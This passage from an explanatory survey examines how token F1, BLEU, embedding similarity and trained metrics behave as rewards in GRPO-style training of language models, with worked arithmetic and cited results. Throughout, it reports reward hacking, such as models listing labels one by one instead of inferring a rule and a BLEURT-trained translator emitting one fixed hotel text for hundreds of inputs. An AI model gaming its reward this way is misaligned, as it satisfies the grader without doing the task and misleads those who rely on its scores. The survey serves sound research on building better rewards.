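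Token F1 can also reward vagueness. If the reference is "June 16, 1911", then "June 1911" scores 0.80, while a full date with the wrong day scores 0.67. A policy that knows the month and year therefore gets a higher expected score by leaving out the day if it is less than 40% sure of it. Neither reward gives credit for "I don't know", so both encourage some kind of guess. These calculations show which answers the rewards favour, but a particular policy may not discover every such strategy.

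Wan and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter agent with token F1 as the reward, then replaced token F1 with the verdicts of a small language model, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, and kept everything else the same. The agent trained on the verdicts did clearly better on average over three runs. A larger Gemini model graded the final test and agreed with the small one on 97.6% of verdicts, so the new reward was much closer to the test than token F1 was. With further changes to the training algorithm, the data and the handling of errors, the share of correct answers reached 71.1%, compared with 61.4% for the original agent.

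*Beyond Outcome Reward* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) examines how agents search when exact match is their only reward. In 23.4% of cases, a 3-billion-parameter agent didn't search at all, repeated a query or sent an invalid one. Its answers matched a reference in 19.8% of the cases with one of these flaws and in 52.0% of the others. The flaws may not have caused the errors, since difficult questions could lead to both.

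The researchers then split training into two stages. In the first, the agent got a reward of 1 if a reference answer appeared anywhere in the text it had retrieved. In the second, it got the usual exact-match reward. The share of flawed searches fell to 7.0%, and the final answers were 8.0% more accurate than those of the strongest agents trained on the final answer alone. Both stages rely on string matching, so the weakness probably came from rewarding only the final answer, and a perfect grader of that answer would have the same weakness.

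### Why word overlap can work for long answers

Many requests, such as one for a letter or a summary, have no single correct answer. Developers usually train models on them with a reward model, a neural network that has learned from human preferences. Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *BLEUBERI*, used BLEU instead, a decades-old score for machine translation. It counts how many of the answer's n-grams, here sequences of one to four words, also occur in the reference. If p_n is the share of n-grams of length n that match, then

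BLEU = B × (p_1 p_2 p_3 p_4)^(1/4).

The factor B penalizes short answers. It equals exp(1 − r/c) if the answer's length c is less than the reference's length r, and 1 otherwise. An answer half as long as the reference can therefore score at most 0.37.

The researchers first checked BLEU against people's choices between two answers to the same request. With five references written by language models, BLEU agreed with people in 74.2% of 889 cases. Two strong reward models reached 76.7% and 77.6%, and a rule that always picked the longer answer reached 65.1%. BLEU depended on good references, and its agreement fell to 60.9% with a single reference from a very small model.

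They then trained three models on the 5,000 requests, out of 50,000, on which the untrained model had the lowest BLEU scores. Most of the requests involved writing. The table shows average scores on four tests of instruction following, with another language model as the judge:

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| GRPO, random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | – |
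| Imitation of the references | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| GRPO, BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| GRPO, reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |

The Llama model had some prior training on the full set of requests. BLEU came close to the reward model on all three, and it can be up to 48 times faster to compute. The random reward did little for the larger Qwen model and harmed the smaller one, so the gains under BLEU didn't come from GRPO alone. Comparing 120 pairs of answers, two people rated the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good in 67.5% and 52.5% of cases. Both were co-authors of the paper but didn't know which model had written which answer.

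Overlap works here, even though it gives the wrong birthday 0.67 and the correct river length 0, mainly because the texts are longer. The correctness of a two-word answer depends on one or two words, whereas a long response contains hundreds of n-grams, many of which reflect its quality. In one example, a user asked for the world population in 2000, in English and Ukrainian. The better response got a higher BLEU score because it shared the requested layout, with two language headings, and the correct figure, 6.1, with the reference.

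GRPO also only needs BLEU to tend to score the better responses to a request higher. Long responses rarely get identical scores, so few groups provide no training signal. And because many good responses are possible, scoring one above another does less harm than marking a correct answer wrong.

BLEU scores matched human judgments poorly on mathematics and reasoning, where equivalent expressions can share few tokens. The training results therefore don't support using BLEU to grade short answers. They also don't show how BLEU would behave over much longer training, since each model went through its 5,000 requests only once.

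### How policies adapt to the rule

A policy can exploit a grader that checks only part of what the designer wants, even if the grader never accepts a wrong string. Gupta and Joshi describe a benchmark of logic tasks in which the model should work out a general rule, but the grader checks only the labels that the rule assigns to examples. Models trained with verifiable rewards learned to list the labels one by one instead of working out the rule. One model did so on up to 74% of the hard tasks.

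Some new habits don't come from the matching rule. After training on BLEU, the smaller Qwen model began 51.6% of its responses with "Certainly!", although fewer than 1% of the references contain the phrase. When trained with a reward model instead, it began 70.6% of its responses with "Sure!". Chang and colleagues suspect that GRPO amplifies slight tendencies left over from the model's original training. This is plausible because GRPO also reinforces words that had no effect on the score.

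In a small open experiment, a researcher trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on 100 school arithmetic problems with a reward that checked only whether the final answer was between tags, not whether the answer was right. The share of properly tagged answers rose from 44% to 100%. Accuracy, measured by the last number in the output, fell from 23% to 2.5%, mostly within the first 20 steps.

This reward's J was about zero, but its errors depended on the format. Training could therefore favour any style of answer that tended to come with tags, possibly one that showed less working. Zhu and Kang found that rewarding only the box could raise a larger model's accuracy, so the effect depends on what the model already does.

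Rewarding correct answers as well as format prevented the damage. With a weight of 0.7 on accuracy and 0.3 on format, accuracy rose from 26% to 33% and the share of tagged answers rose from 39% to 84%. Wan and colleagues likewise found that a small bonus for correctly formatted wrong answers made almost no difference to their search agent.

In a third run, the model got a reward if the correct number appeared anywhere in its output. Accuracy rose from 26% to 34% when the last number in the output was graded as the answer, but the share of answers given inside tags fell from 39% to 6%. Grading only the text between the tags would have made the model look much worse after training.

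The researcher also compared three ways of extracting the answer. Taking the last number was the most accurate on 500 outputs, but using it as the reward gave the worst result in the main test, where the score fell from 46% before training to 32%. That test had only 50 problems, each setting was run once, and the ranking changed when the model sampled its answers instead of always choosing the most probable token.

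## What happens when embedding similarity is the reward?

Under exact match, a group of answers that all pass or all fail does not update the policy. Similarity scores are continuous, so two different answers almost never get the same score, and nearly every group produces an update. Whether that update helps depends on how the scores rank the answers.

### How GRPO treats a graded score

Suppose the policy answers a question four times, always wrongly, and the answers have cosine similarities of 0.91, 0.90, 0.88 and 0.87 to the reference. Subtracting the mean (0.89) and dividing by the standard deviation (0.0158) gives advantages of about +1.26, +0.63, −0.63 and −1.26. Training on these advantages makes two of the wrong answers more likely, about as strongly as it would reinforce correct answers in a group where half are right. Exact match would score all four answers zero, so there would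 be no update.

If the answer scored 0.91 is closer to the truth than the one scored 0.87, the difference in reward gives the policy some guidance on a question it can't yet solve. If the difference comes from wording, the update is noise.

Suppose one of four answers is a correct paraphrase with a similarity of 0.86, and the other three are wrong but copy most of the reference, with similarities of 0.93, 0.92 and 0.91. The correct answer gets an advantage of about −1.67, and the wrong ones get +0.93, +0.56 and +0.19. Training then makes the correct answer less likely and the wrong ones more likely. Exact match would do less harm here. It would also misjudge the paraphrase, but it would reject all four answers and leave the policy unchanged.

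Adding a constant to every score in a group, or multiplying every score by the same positive number, doesn't change the advantages. Only the order and relative spacing of the answers within each group matter. An embedding model that rates almost everything between 0.8 and 1 is therefore no worse as a reward than one that spreads its scores out, and a high average score isn't evidence of a good reward. Dividing by the standard deviation makes tiny differences count. Without that division, the advantages in the first example would be at most 0.02 in size, compared with 0.5 in a group that exact match splits evenly.

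Ranking answers within a group is also the hardest task for an embedding, because answers to the same question often differ only in a name, a number or a negation. A similarity score can separate on-topic answers from off-topic ones, and so agree well with human ratings over a whole dataset, but still rank the answers to any one question badly.

With a similarity reward, the policy also keeps changing after it has solved a question. If four correct answers score 0.95, 0.94, 0.94 and 0.93, their advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, so the policy keeps moving towards the reference's wording.

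### Why vague answers can pay

The policy writes its answer without access to the reference, so it can at best aim for a high similarity on average. Let v be the embedding of the answer and u that of the reference, both scaled to length 1. The expected reward is

E[cos(v, u)] = v · E[u],

which is largest when v points in the direction of E[u], the average of all the references that the policy considers possible.

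Embedding similarity favours hedging in a way that exact match doesn't. Suppose two answers are equally likely to be the reference and their embeddings have a similarity of 0.8. Naming one of them earns 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.90 on average. A text whose embedding lies exactly halfway between the two earns √((1 + 0.8)/2), or about 0.95, whichever is right. It might name both answers, or mention only what they have in common. Naming one answer would earn more only if the policy were more than about 74% sure of it. However, there may be no text with exactly the halfway embedding, and a policy may not find one that comes close.

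A policy that cannot answer a question could instead produce generic text whose embedding is close to the average of all the reference embeddings in the dataset. Embeddings cluster in a narrow cone, so text near the middle of the cone is fairly similar to every reference.

### Explanations, translations and continuations

Pappone, Lazzaroni and colleagues (2025), in *Shaping Explanations*, used a reward that works against such generic texts. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to answer questions from the Italian medical-school entrance exam and explain its answers. The reward for an explanation was

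R = 4 [cos(v, u) − cos(v, m)],

where v is the embedding of the model's explanation, u that of a tutor's explanation, and m an average over randomly chosen texts from the dataset. The researchers subtracted the second term because all explanations had high similarities to each other. If the term were the same for every answer, GRPO would cancel it. But it depends on v, so an explanation that would fit almost any question loses reward compared with a specific one.

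The model also got a reward of 1 if its final answer exactly matched the correct option, and further rewards for using the right tags and for writing out some reasoning. After 1,000 steps with six answers per question, three language models compared anonymised explanations from different versions of the model, mainly for soundness, clarity and completeness. The researchers converted these preferences into Elo ratings, the system used for chess players:

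| Reward for the explanation | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 1554 |
| Cosine similarity plus ROUGE-L | 1542 |
| ROUGE-L | 1507 |
| Verdict of a language model | 1481 |
| (no reinforcement learning) | 1485 |

The 47-point gap between cosine similarity and ROUGE-L means that the judges would prefer the cosine-trained model's explanation about 57% of the time. None of the judges supplied the cosine reward, so this is independent evidence of an improvement, although no person rated the explanations. Accuracy hardly depended on the reward for the explanation, at 58.1% with cosine similarity and 58.0% with either ROUGE-L or the language model's verdict. Exact match still determined the reward for the answer itself, and similarity affected only the explanation.

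Translation also has many acceptable outputs. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, used cosine similarity to improve a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model at translating between Tibetan and Chinese and at writing Tibetan headlines. They first trained it to imitate 5,000 examples, so that it could produce usable text. They then ran GRPO on about 90,000 more translations or 15,000 headlines, with eight outputs per prompt. An embedding model trained on Chinese and Tibetan sentence pairs provided the similarity s, and the reward was

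R = 0 if s ≤ τ, and (s − τ)/(1 − τ) otherwise,

where τ is a minimum level of similarity that the model had reached by imitation.

This formula changes the ranking or relative spacing of outputs in a group only when some of them score below τ. For example, without a threshold, four outputs with similarities of 0.70, 0.60, 0.50 and 0.30 have advantages of +1.18, +0.51, −0.17 and −1.52. With τ = 0.55, the advantages become +1.63, 0, −0.82 and −0.82, so training concentrates on the best output and no longer distinguishes poor outputs from very poor ones.

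Reinforcement learning raised the BLEU score of the translations from 0.395 to 0.452 and the ROUGE-L score of the headlines from 0.220 to 0.253. Neither score was part of the reward, so the model had learned more than how to please the embedding model. A comparison with imitation training on all the data gave mixed results:

| | Translation, imitation | Translation, cosine reward | Headlines, imitation | Headlines, cosine reward |
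|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU or ROUGE-L | 0.601 | 0.452 | 0.310 | 0.253 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.828 | 0.716 | 0.650 | 0.640 |
| Preferred by GPT-5.2 | 59.2% | 33.5% | 35.1% | 51.2% |
| Chinese reading test | 41.8 | 47.0 | 44.2 | 45.1 |

Imitation produced better translations by every measure, including the cosine similarity that the other model was trained to maximise. GPT-5.2 preferred the cosine-trained model only for headlines, where a good output can differ greatly from the reference. The cosine-trained model retained more of its Chinese ability (last row), which Zhang and colleagues credit to the reward. But they used a learning rate 40 times lower for reinforcement learning than for imitation, and the smaller updates could explain part of the difference.

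They also compared cosine similarity with BLEU as the reward for translation. The model trained on cosine similarity reached a cosine similarity of 0.716, and the one trained on BLEU reached 0.638. The first model had an advantage in this comparison because it was trained to raise the same score used to evaluate both.

The reward included a check that the output didn't mix languages, because a multilingual embedding model can give mixed text a high score. In a run that combined BLEU and cosine similarity without this check, the model often mixed Tibetan and Chinese. Its similarity fell from 0.559 before reinforcement learning to 0.231 at the end. The mixed text evidently didn't score well, so this looks more like a failure of training than a successful exploit of the reward.

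Hwang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforced Fast Weights via Next-Sequence Prediction*, made a more direct comparison with string matching. They studied two small language models that compress everything they have read into a memory of fixed size. At selected points in a long text, the model wrote the next few tokens and got a reward for their closeness to the actual continuation. One version of the reward was the average cosine similarity between the model's own internal vectors for the predicted and the actual tokens. The other was the share of predicted tokens that were identical to the actual ones. The researchers then measured performance on 12 tasks with long inputs, such as answering questions about documents and completing code:

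| Training | LaCT, 760 million parameters | DeltaNet, 1.3 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary next-token training | 13.5 | 15.7 |
| Reward for identical tokens | 16.6 | 16.5 |
| Cosine reward | 16.9 | 17.0 |

Training with the cosine similarity reward led to scores 0.3 and 0.5 points higher than training with the string-based reward, on tests unrelated to the reward. Either reward produced most of the gain over ordinary training. The string-based reward was also more lenient than exact match usually is, because it gave partial credit for each matching token. Each group contained continuations from different points in a text, whereas a normal GRPO group contains several answers to the same question.

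The cosine reward worked best for continuations of five tokens and less well for seven. When the researchers adapted the models to a particular prompt just before the models answered it, they rewarded identical tokens instead, because remembering the exact content mattered more there than generalising from it.

### References that are worse than the policy

A similarity reward moves the policy towards the reference answers, which helps only if those answers are better than the policy's own. In *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained two Qwen2.5 models with GRPO on about 29,500 requests for long answers and compared four rewards: BERTScore, ROUGE-L, a general reward model with 3 billion parameters, and their own small grader, PrefBERT. The reference answers came from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, an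 older OpenAI model, and documents such as Wikipedia articles.

PrefBERT has 150 million parameters and reads the reference and the answer together. Its developers trained it on 19,000 answers that already had quality ratings from 1 to 5. It predicts the rating on a scale from 0 to 1, and this prediction is the reward. GPT-4 rated the trained models' answers to 3,346 other requests, and four of the paper's authors rated answers to 150 of them without knowing which model had written which. Both used a scale from 1 to 5. The table gives the results for the 3-billion-parameter model:

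| Training | GPT-4's rating | Human rating | Words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.59 | 3.21 | 194 |
| GRPO, BERTScore | 3.49 | 3.23 | 180 |
| GRPO, ROUGE-L | 3.37 | 3.31 | 182 |
| GRPO, PrefBERT | 3.98 | 3.36 | 258 |
| GRPO, general reward model | 3.99 | 2.55 | 710 |
| Imitation of the references | 2.59 | 1.93 | 146 |

GPT-4 rated the larger model slightly lower after training with BERTScore as the reward, while human raters saw almost no change. GPT-4's rating of the smaller model, which has 1.5 billion parameters, fell much more, from 3.21 to 2.47. Training the smaller model with ROUGE-L lowered its rating to 2.62, while training it with PrefBERT raised it to 3.74.

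Li and colleagues suggest that BERTScore and ROUGE-L may have been too weak a signal, because the average reward rose by only 0.25 and 0.05 respectively during training. But GRPO rescales the rewards in each group, so a narrow range of scores doesn't by itself make the updates small. It seems more likely that the updates were large enough but trained the model to resemble poor references. Imitating the same references did even more damage to the larger model, and the smaller model's losses also fit this explanation. On the Reddit questions, training with BERTScore lowered the smaller model's rating from 3.61 to 2.34, close to the 2.18 that imitation produced. On the requests with answers from the OpenAI model, where imitation did little harm, BERTScore lowered the rating only from 3.44 to 3.05.

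In Chang and colleagues' experiments, imitating the references improved the policy, and so did training on BLEU, although BLEU is a cruder score than BERTScore. The quality of the references may therefore have mattered more than the choice between word overlap and embeddings.

PrefBERT used the same weak references without this problem. Because it learned from quality ratings, it can give a high score to a good answer that differs from the reference, which a similarity measure alone can't do. But its advantage was smaller with human raters than with GPT-4, and some of the advantage may be due to formatting. After training with PrefBERT as the reward, the model used structured formatting in 81% of its answers, up from 29%, and the raters often remarked that such answers were easier to read.

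GPT-4 rated the policy trained on the general reward model highest of all, but people found its 710-word answers tiresome and placed it below the untrained model. A language model that grades the final answers can share a weakness with the reward model, here a preference for length, even if the two are different models.

### Adding similarity to other rewards

Several of these studies added similarity to other rewards. How much it then counts depends on whether the program adds the rewards before or after normalising them. Suppose that four answers get the following rewards for correctness and similarity:

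| Answer | Correctness | Similarity | Advantage, added first | Advantage, normalised first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.50 | +1.10 | +1.00 |
| B | 1 | 0.40 | +0.88 | −0.41 |
| C | 0 | 0.60 | −0.88 | +0.41 |
| D | 0 | 0.50 | −1.10 | −1.00 |

If the program adds the two rewards and then normalises the sum, correctness dominates because it varies more. If it normalises each reward separately and then adds the results, a difference of 0.1 in similarity counts for more than the difference between right and wrong. The wrong answer C then gets a positive advantage and the correct answer B gets a negative one.

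Pappone and colleagues added the rewards together first, so similarity had its full effect only in groups where the other rewards were all equal, such as when all six answers were correct and properly formatted. This works well if correctness matters most, but they describe their unweighted sum as a simplification that lets rewards with different ranges count unequally.

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Decomposed Reinforcement Learning for Immersive Video Role-Playing*, normalised first. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to watch a film clip and reply as one of the characters. One reward was the BERTScore between the reply and a reference line. Three other rewards measured the format, how well the model's description of the scene matched the video, and how much the model's reasoning raised the probability of the reference line. With weights of 1.0 for format and BERTScore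 and 0.8 for the other two, the average rating from GPT-5-mini rose from 69.2 to 73.1.

With all reward weights at 1.0, replies were rated 74.1 for fitting the visible scene and 70.5 for fitting the character and situation. When the researchers raised only BERTScore's weight, to 1.2, these ratings fell to 71.4 and 67.3. They suspect the model had begun to favour superficial resemblance to the reference line. Chance may also have contributed, because the drop is surprisingly large for such a small change and the main results come from single training runs. The ablation doesn't isolate BERTScore's effect, because it removed only the video and reasoning rewards.

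### Text that scores well against any reference

Researchers used text metrics as rewards long before GRPO. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) traces this history. In the mid-2010s, researchers trained models for translation, image captioning and summarization with BLEU, ROUGE and similar scores as rewards. The models learned to produce the rewarded words without forming fluent sentences. From about 2018, metrics that compare meaning reduced this problem. BLEURT followed in 2020, and researchers tried it as a reward in 2021.

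Gehrmann argues that metrics and reward models do the same job but that the two fields rarely learn from each other. Fewer than 10% of the citations in either field go to the other. In one test on pairs of difficult English-to-Chinese translations, a 2022 translation metric with 550 million parameters picked the one people preferred 86% of the time, compared with 80% for GPT-4o, although GPT-4o was much better on Chinese-to-English. Such tests use fixed translations, so they don't measure how reliable a metric remains once a model is trained to maximize it.

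Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, measured this for several metrics. They first trained translation models in the usual way, on six language directions, and then trained each one further to maximise a single metric. Their method was minimum risk training, an older relative of GRPO. For each source sentence x, the model generates 12 candidate translations y, and training minimises

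Σ P(y | x) Δ(y, reference),

where P is the probability that the model assigns to a candidate and Δ is its loss under the metric. Candidates that the metric rates highly become more likely at the expense of the others.

The researchers tracked all the metrics during each run. The table shows the percentage changes for English to German at the point where the training metric peaked. COMET is another neural network trained on human ratings of translations. A fall of more than 100% means the score turned negative.

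| Metric used for training | Change in that metric | BLEU | BERTScore | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | +0.7 | +0.7 | +0.7 | +4.6 |
| COMET | +13.4 | −14.8 | −3.0 | +13.4 |
| BLEURT | +15.0 | −100 | −107 | −435 |
| BARTScore | +92.2 | −100 | −177 | −574 |

The model trained on BLEURT learned to produce a German text praising a hotel's location and helpful staff, partly in garbled words. BLEURT scored this text 0.87 against the reference "123", 0.90 against "a", and 0.83 against "May the sunshine always be with you." The model gave this text as its translation of 689 of the 3,003 test sentences and a nearly identical one for another 386. The model trained on BARTScore for German to English often produced only "Mallorca!", repeated many times.

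The hotel text probably came from the training data, which contained many hotel reviews, so the model was already likely to produce such sentences. BLEURT's training data came partly from the same kind of source, which may be why it rated them so highly. Training on BLEURT caused no such collapse for translation into English, but training on BARTScore lowered the other metrics in every translation direction.

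BERTScore was stable, probably because it compares the texts word by word, so no fixed text can score well against every reference. BLEURT's score comes from a trained network without this constraint. When Yan and colleagues trained on BLEURT and BERTScore together, the repeated sentences disappeared. PrefBERT is a trained network like BLEURT, so it could have similar weaknesses, although one pass through the training data didn't expose any that the human raters noticed.

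The stability of BERTScore is weaker evidence than it seems, because training with it peaked after only 100 steps, compared with 5,750 for BLEURT, so the model changed very little. Nobody rated the translations by hand in these comparisons, and the researchers warn that metrics may share defects that comparing them would not reveal. If a translation copies the reference except for one wrong number, BLEU, BERTScore and COMET may all rate it highly.

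### Preserving meaning and getting a fact right

None of these training runs used similarity to decide whether a short factual answer was correct. The closest is an experiment in *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026), which trained a model to reconstruct a sentence from one of the internal vectors a different language model produced when given that sentence. The reconstruction had to preserve particular facts. For a sentence about an awards ceremony hosted by Carl Reiner on March 9, 2002, a poor reconstruction might mention only that a ceremony took place, or name the wrong host.

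To test a reconstruction, another language model used it to answer one question about the gist of the original sentence and one about a detail. The same model then graded the answers against the original sentence.

The researchers didn't use GRPO. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of outputs and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one. For each vector they generated eight reconstructions, and a reward picked the best and the worst. As in GRPO, what matters is how the reward ranks several outputs for the same input. The table compares three ways of choosing the pairs:

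| Pairs chosen by | BERTScore | Gist | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| (before DPO) | 0.424 | 0.254 | 0.335 |
| BERTScore | 0.423 | 0.247 | 0.332 |
| Answers to the gist question | 0.348 | 0.363 | 0.422 |
| Answers to the detail question | 0.364 | 0.324 | 0.405 |

Choosing pairs by BERTScore slightly lowered both gist and detail, but the losses are so small that they may be due to chance. BERTScore itself didn't rise either, so this run shows a lack of benefit more than harm. The other two runs recovered much more of the content while BERTScore fell, so for these texts a higher BERTScore didn't mean that more of the facts had survived. However, the same language model chose the pairs and graded the results in those two runs, so some of their gain may reflect its preferences.

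The difference between this task and writing headlines or explanations helps explain the mixed record. As with BLEU and long answers, the similarity score does little harm by ranking one good headline above another, and moving towards good references usually improves the text. But a question about a date has one correct answer, and a competent policy's wrong answers differ from it by a digit or two. The score then ranks the group mostly by wording, as in the example of the correct paraphrase with an advantage of −1.67.

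Someone watching only the reward curve wouldn't see the problem. In that example, the four answers have an average similarity of 0.905, and one is correct. If training continued until the policy always gave the highest-scoring answer, the average similarity would rise to 0.93, but none of the answers would be correct.

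## How can grading errors be reduced or corrected?

Gupta and Joshi report that researchers have tested almost every remedy against only one kind of error. In their survey, only seven studies tested a defence against exploitable false positives during training, each on one task or a few models. Re-checking rejected answers with TinyV addresses false negatives, and alternating with a perfect grader addresses plateaus and collapse. Trained equivalence classifiers reduce both kinds of error on fixed answers. Other remedies change the update, the embedding or the comparison, or do without a grader.

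### Undoing the average effect of random errors

If errors are random and their rates are known, a program can correct the reward. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai and colleagues start from the expected grade, b + J r*, where b is the false-positive rate and r* the true reward. Solving for r* gives their "backward" correction:

r̂ = (r − b) / J.

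The similarity grader that accepts 33% of wrong answers and rejects 5% of correct ones has a J of 1 − 0.33 − 0.05 = 0.62. The corrected reward is (1 − 0.33)/0.62 = 1.08 for an accepted answer and −0.33/0.62 = −0.53 for a rejected one. Correct answers then average 0.95 × 1.08 − 0.05 × 0.53 = 1, and wrong ones average 0.33 × 1.08 − 0.67 × 0.53 = 0, as they would with a perfect grader.

Dividing by J makes individual grades no more reliable and magnifies their noise. With J = 0.1, the grades of accepted and rejected answers would differ by 10 instead of 1.

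The "forward" correction needs only the false-negative rate a. It multiplies the update for an accepted answer by a, and the update for a rejected one by a − 1. For a correct answer, which the grader accepts with probability 1 − a, the average is

(1 − a) a + a (a − 1) = 0.

For a wrong answer it is

b a + (1 − b)(a − 1) = −(1 − a − b) = −J.

On average, correct answers contribute nothing to the update, and wrong ones become less likely. Since the probabilities of all answers add up to 1, this makes correct answers more likely. The false-positive rate affects only the size of the update, not its direction.

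### Why GRPO cancels a simple correction

Both corrections only shift and rescale the grades, and GRPO's normalisation cancels both changes. If the similarity grader accepts two of four answers, the corrected rewards are 1.08, 1.08, −0.53 and −0.53, but the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1, as they were without the correction.

Cai and colleagues therefore skip the division by the group's standard deviation. For the backward correction, they subtract the average corrected reward of the other answers in the group and divide by a fixed or slowly changing number. Subtracting the average still removes b, so with a fixed divisor the correction only multiplies the differences between rewards by 1/J. If J is the same for every question, this is equivalent to a higher learning rate and a weaker KL penalty. The correction can still help, because without it the KL penalty would keep the policy closer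 to the starting model when J is low.

The forward weight equals the grade minus a constant, r − (1 − a). In theory, subtracting a constant from every reward doesn't change the average update, so an error in a should matter little. In the experiments, the forward correction worked about equally well over a range of assumed rates, while the backward correction got worse when the assumed error rates were too high. In practice the constant matters somewhat, because batches are finite and clipping limits some updates. The forward correction also doesn't subtract the group's average, so a group of answers that all pass or all fail still produces an update.

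The researchers first tested the corrections on random errors, with a false-positive rate of 10% and a false-negative rate of 20%. Training without a correction lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, from 73.9% to 43.9%. With either correction, accuracy stayed at about 74%.

They then set the false-negative rate to 5% for some answer formats and 45% for others, with a false-positive rate of 20% throughout. Averaged over six mathematics tests, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 20.3% before training, 17.6% after uncorrected training, 31.2% with the backward correction and 31.9% with the forward one. The corrected runs also omitted the division by the group's standard deviation, so the correction may not explain the whole difference.

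### Estimating the false-negative rate during training

The forward correction needs a current estimate of the false-negative rate. Cai and colleagues get it by having a second grader re-check some of the rejected answers, a procedure they call appeals:

1. A rule grades every answer.
2. The program sends each rejected answer to TinyV with a probability of 10%.
3. It divides the number of overturned rejections by 0.1 to estimate how many correct answers the rule rejected in total.
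4. It divides this estimate by the sum of the estimate and the number of accepted answers.
5. It averages the result with earlier estimates, giving recent ones more weight.

Suppose the rule accepts 400 answers and rejects 600. The program sends about 60 of the rejected answers to TinyV, which overturns 10. That suggests 100 false negatives among the 600 rejections, for a false-negative rate of 100/(100 + 400) = 20%. The calculation assumes that the rule never accepts a wrong answer and that TinyV is right. If TinyV wrongly overturns rejections, the estimate will be too high.

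The table gives the average percentage of problems solved on the six mathematics tests, with one attempt per problem:

| Model | Before training | Rule | Rule, some rejections re-checked | Re-checking and forward correction | Language model as grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 30.1 | 33.7 | 27.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 51.2 | 53.2 | 49.6 |
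| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.6 | 15.9 | 14.1 | 17.3 | 8.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 39.3 | 43.1 | 29.6 |

With the correction, the models scored 1.4 to 2.4 points higher than with the rule alone. This gain was much smaller than in the tests with artificial errors. With eight attempts per problem, two of the four models did slightly worse with the correction than with the rule alone.

Re-checking a sample of the rejected answers without the correction lowered three models' scores, possibly because only a tenth of the rejected answers were re-checked, so two equally correct answers in a group could receive different grades.

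### Correcting the standard deviation as well

The group's standard deviation reflects grading errors as well as real differences between answers. *Noise-corrected GRPO* replaces it with an estimate of the spread of the true rewards. The corrected reward of a correct answer has a variance of a(1 − a)/J² from grading errors alone, and that of a wrong answer has b(1 − b)/J². The method subtracts both contributions, weighted by the average corrected reward m:

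Z = Var(r̂) − [m a(1 − a) + (1 − m) b(1 − b)] / J².

The program then divides by √Z. In a small group Z can turn out negative, so the program sets a minimum.

To estimate two reward models' error rates, the researchers set aside a fifth of the GSM8K training problems, about 1,500, and changed numbers in half of the correct solutions to make them wrong. One model accepted 2.0% of the wrong solutions and rejected 39.2% of the correct ones. The other accepted 21.6% of the wrong solutions and rejected 32.4% of the correct ones. This method requires labelled data, and a policy's own mistakes may be harder to detect than altered numbers.

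The correction improved accuracy on GSM8K by 2.3 to 6.7 points in all six comparisons with these reward models. On programming problems, with a reward model that accepted 53% of wrong solutions, the gains were 0.1 and 1.5 points.

Some of these differences may be due to chance. In two runs, the researchers corrected the rewards but kept the usual standard deviation. They explain that GRPO cancels such a correction, so the scores should have matched uncorrected training. But the scores differed by 3.7 points with one reward model and 0.8 with the other.

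With random false-positive and false-negative rates of 10% and 20%, the correction raised the score of Llama-3.2-1B from 59.8% to 71.0%. This gain, too, is hard to explain as the removal of noise, because training with perfect grades reached only 65.7%. The run used a version of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation, so the correction only multiplied every advantage by 1/J, or 1.43. The larger updates may have helped this model regardless of the grading errors.

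### Errors that these corrections miss

Both methods assume that the error rates don't depend on what the policy writes. The earlier example of a grader that accepts every correct answer and every wrong answer containing "Certainly" violates this assumption. If 5% of wrong answers contain the word, b = 0.05 and J = 0.95, and the backward correction gives an accepted answer a reward of (1 − 0.05)/0.95 = 1. A wrong answer with "Certainly" therefore still gets the same reward as a correct one, and the word can still become more common in the policy's answers. Gupta and Joshi note that nobody has tested either method against an exploitable false positive.

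Wrong reference answers are also a problem. Zhu and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on data in which half the references were wrong, and tried the forward correction and several other modifications of GRPO. The best of them only matched plain GRPO, and all of them scored more than 3 points lower on MATH-500 than a model trained on correct references. Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction failed even when it used the true error rates.

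An error rate averaged over the dataset doesn't show which questions have a wrong reference answer. A correction based on that rate applies the same weights to all questions, so it can't reverse the updates on those with wrong references.

In Gupta and Joshi's review, rechecking the references was the only remedy that worked for this kind of error. For the 600 database-query tasks, one member of Zhu and Kang's team proposed each correction, a second person verified it, and a third settled disagreements. This takes a lot of work, but only once per dataset, whereas a correction to the updates has to run throughout training.

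### Training embeddings to detect changed facts

Ordinary contrastive training does little to make an embedding model separate two texts that differ in one fact. *Focus On Facts* (Adeola, 2026) introduces a dataset of 83,263 triplets to change this. Each triplet consists of a text, a rewrite that keeps the facts but changes the style, and a near-copy with one altered fact. For example, the near-copy of a physics abstract replaces a magnesium surface with a beryllium one. A language model wrote the rewrites and near-copies from sources such as Wikipedia, scientific abstracts and short stories.

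Adeola used them to train an embedding model with 80 million parameters. The loss was the usual contrastive one, but every text now had its own altered copy among the texts to move away from. On 8,327 triplets not used for training, the results were:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity to the faithful rewrite | 0.827 | 0.982 |
| Average similarity to the altered copy | 0.992 | 0.950 |
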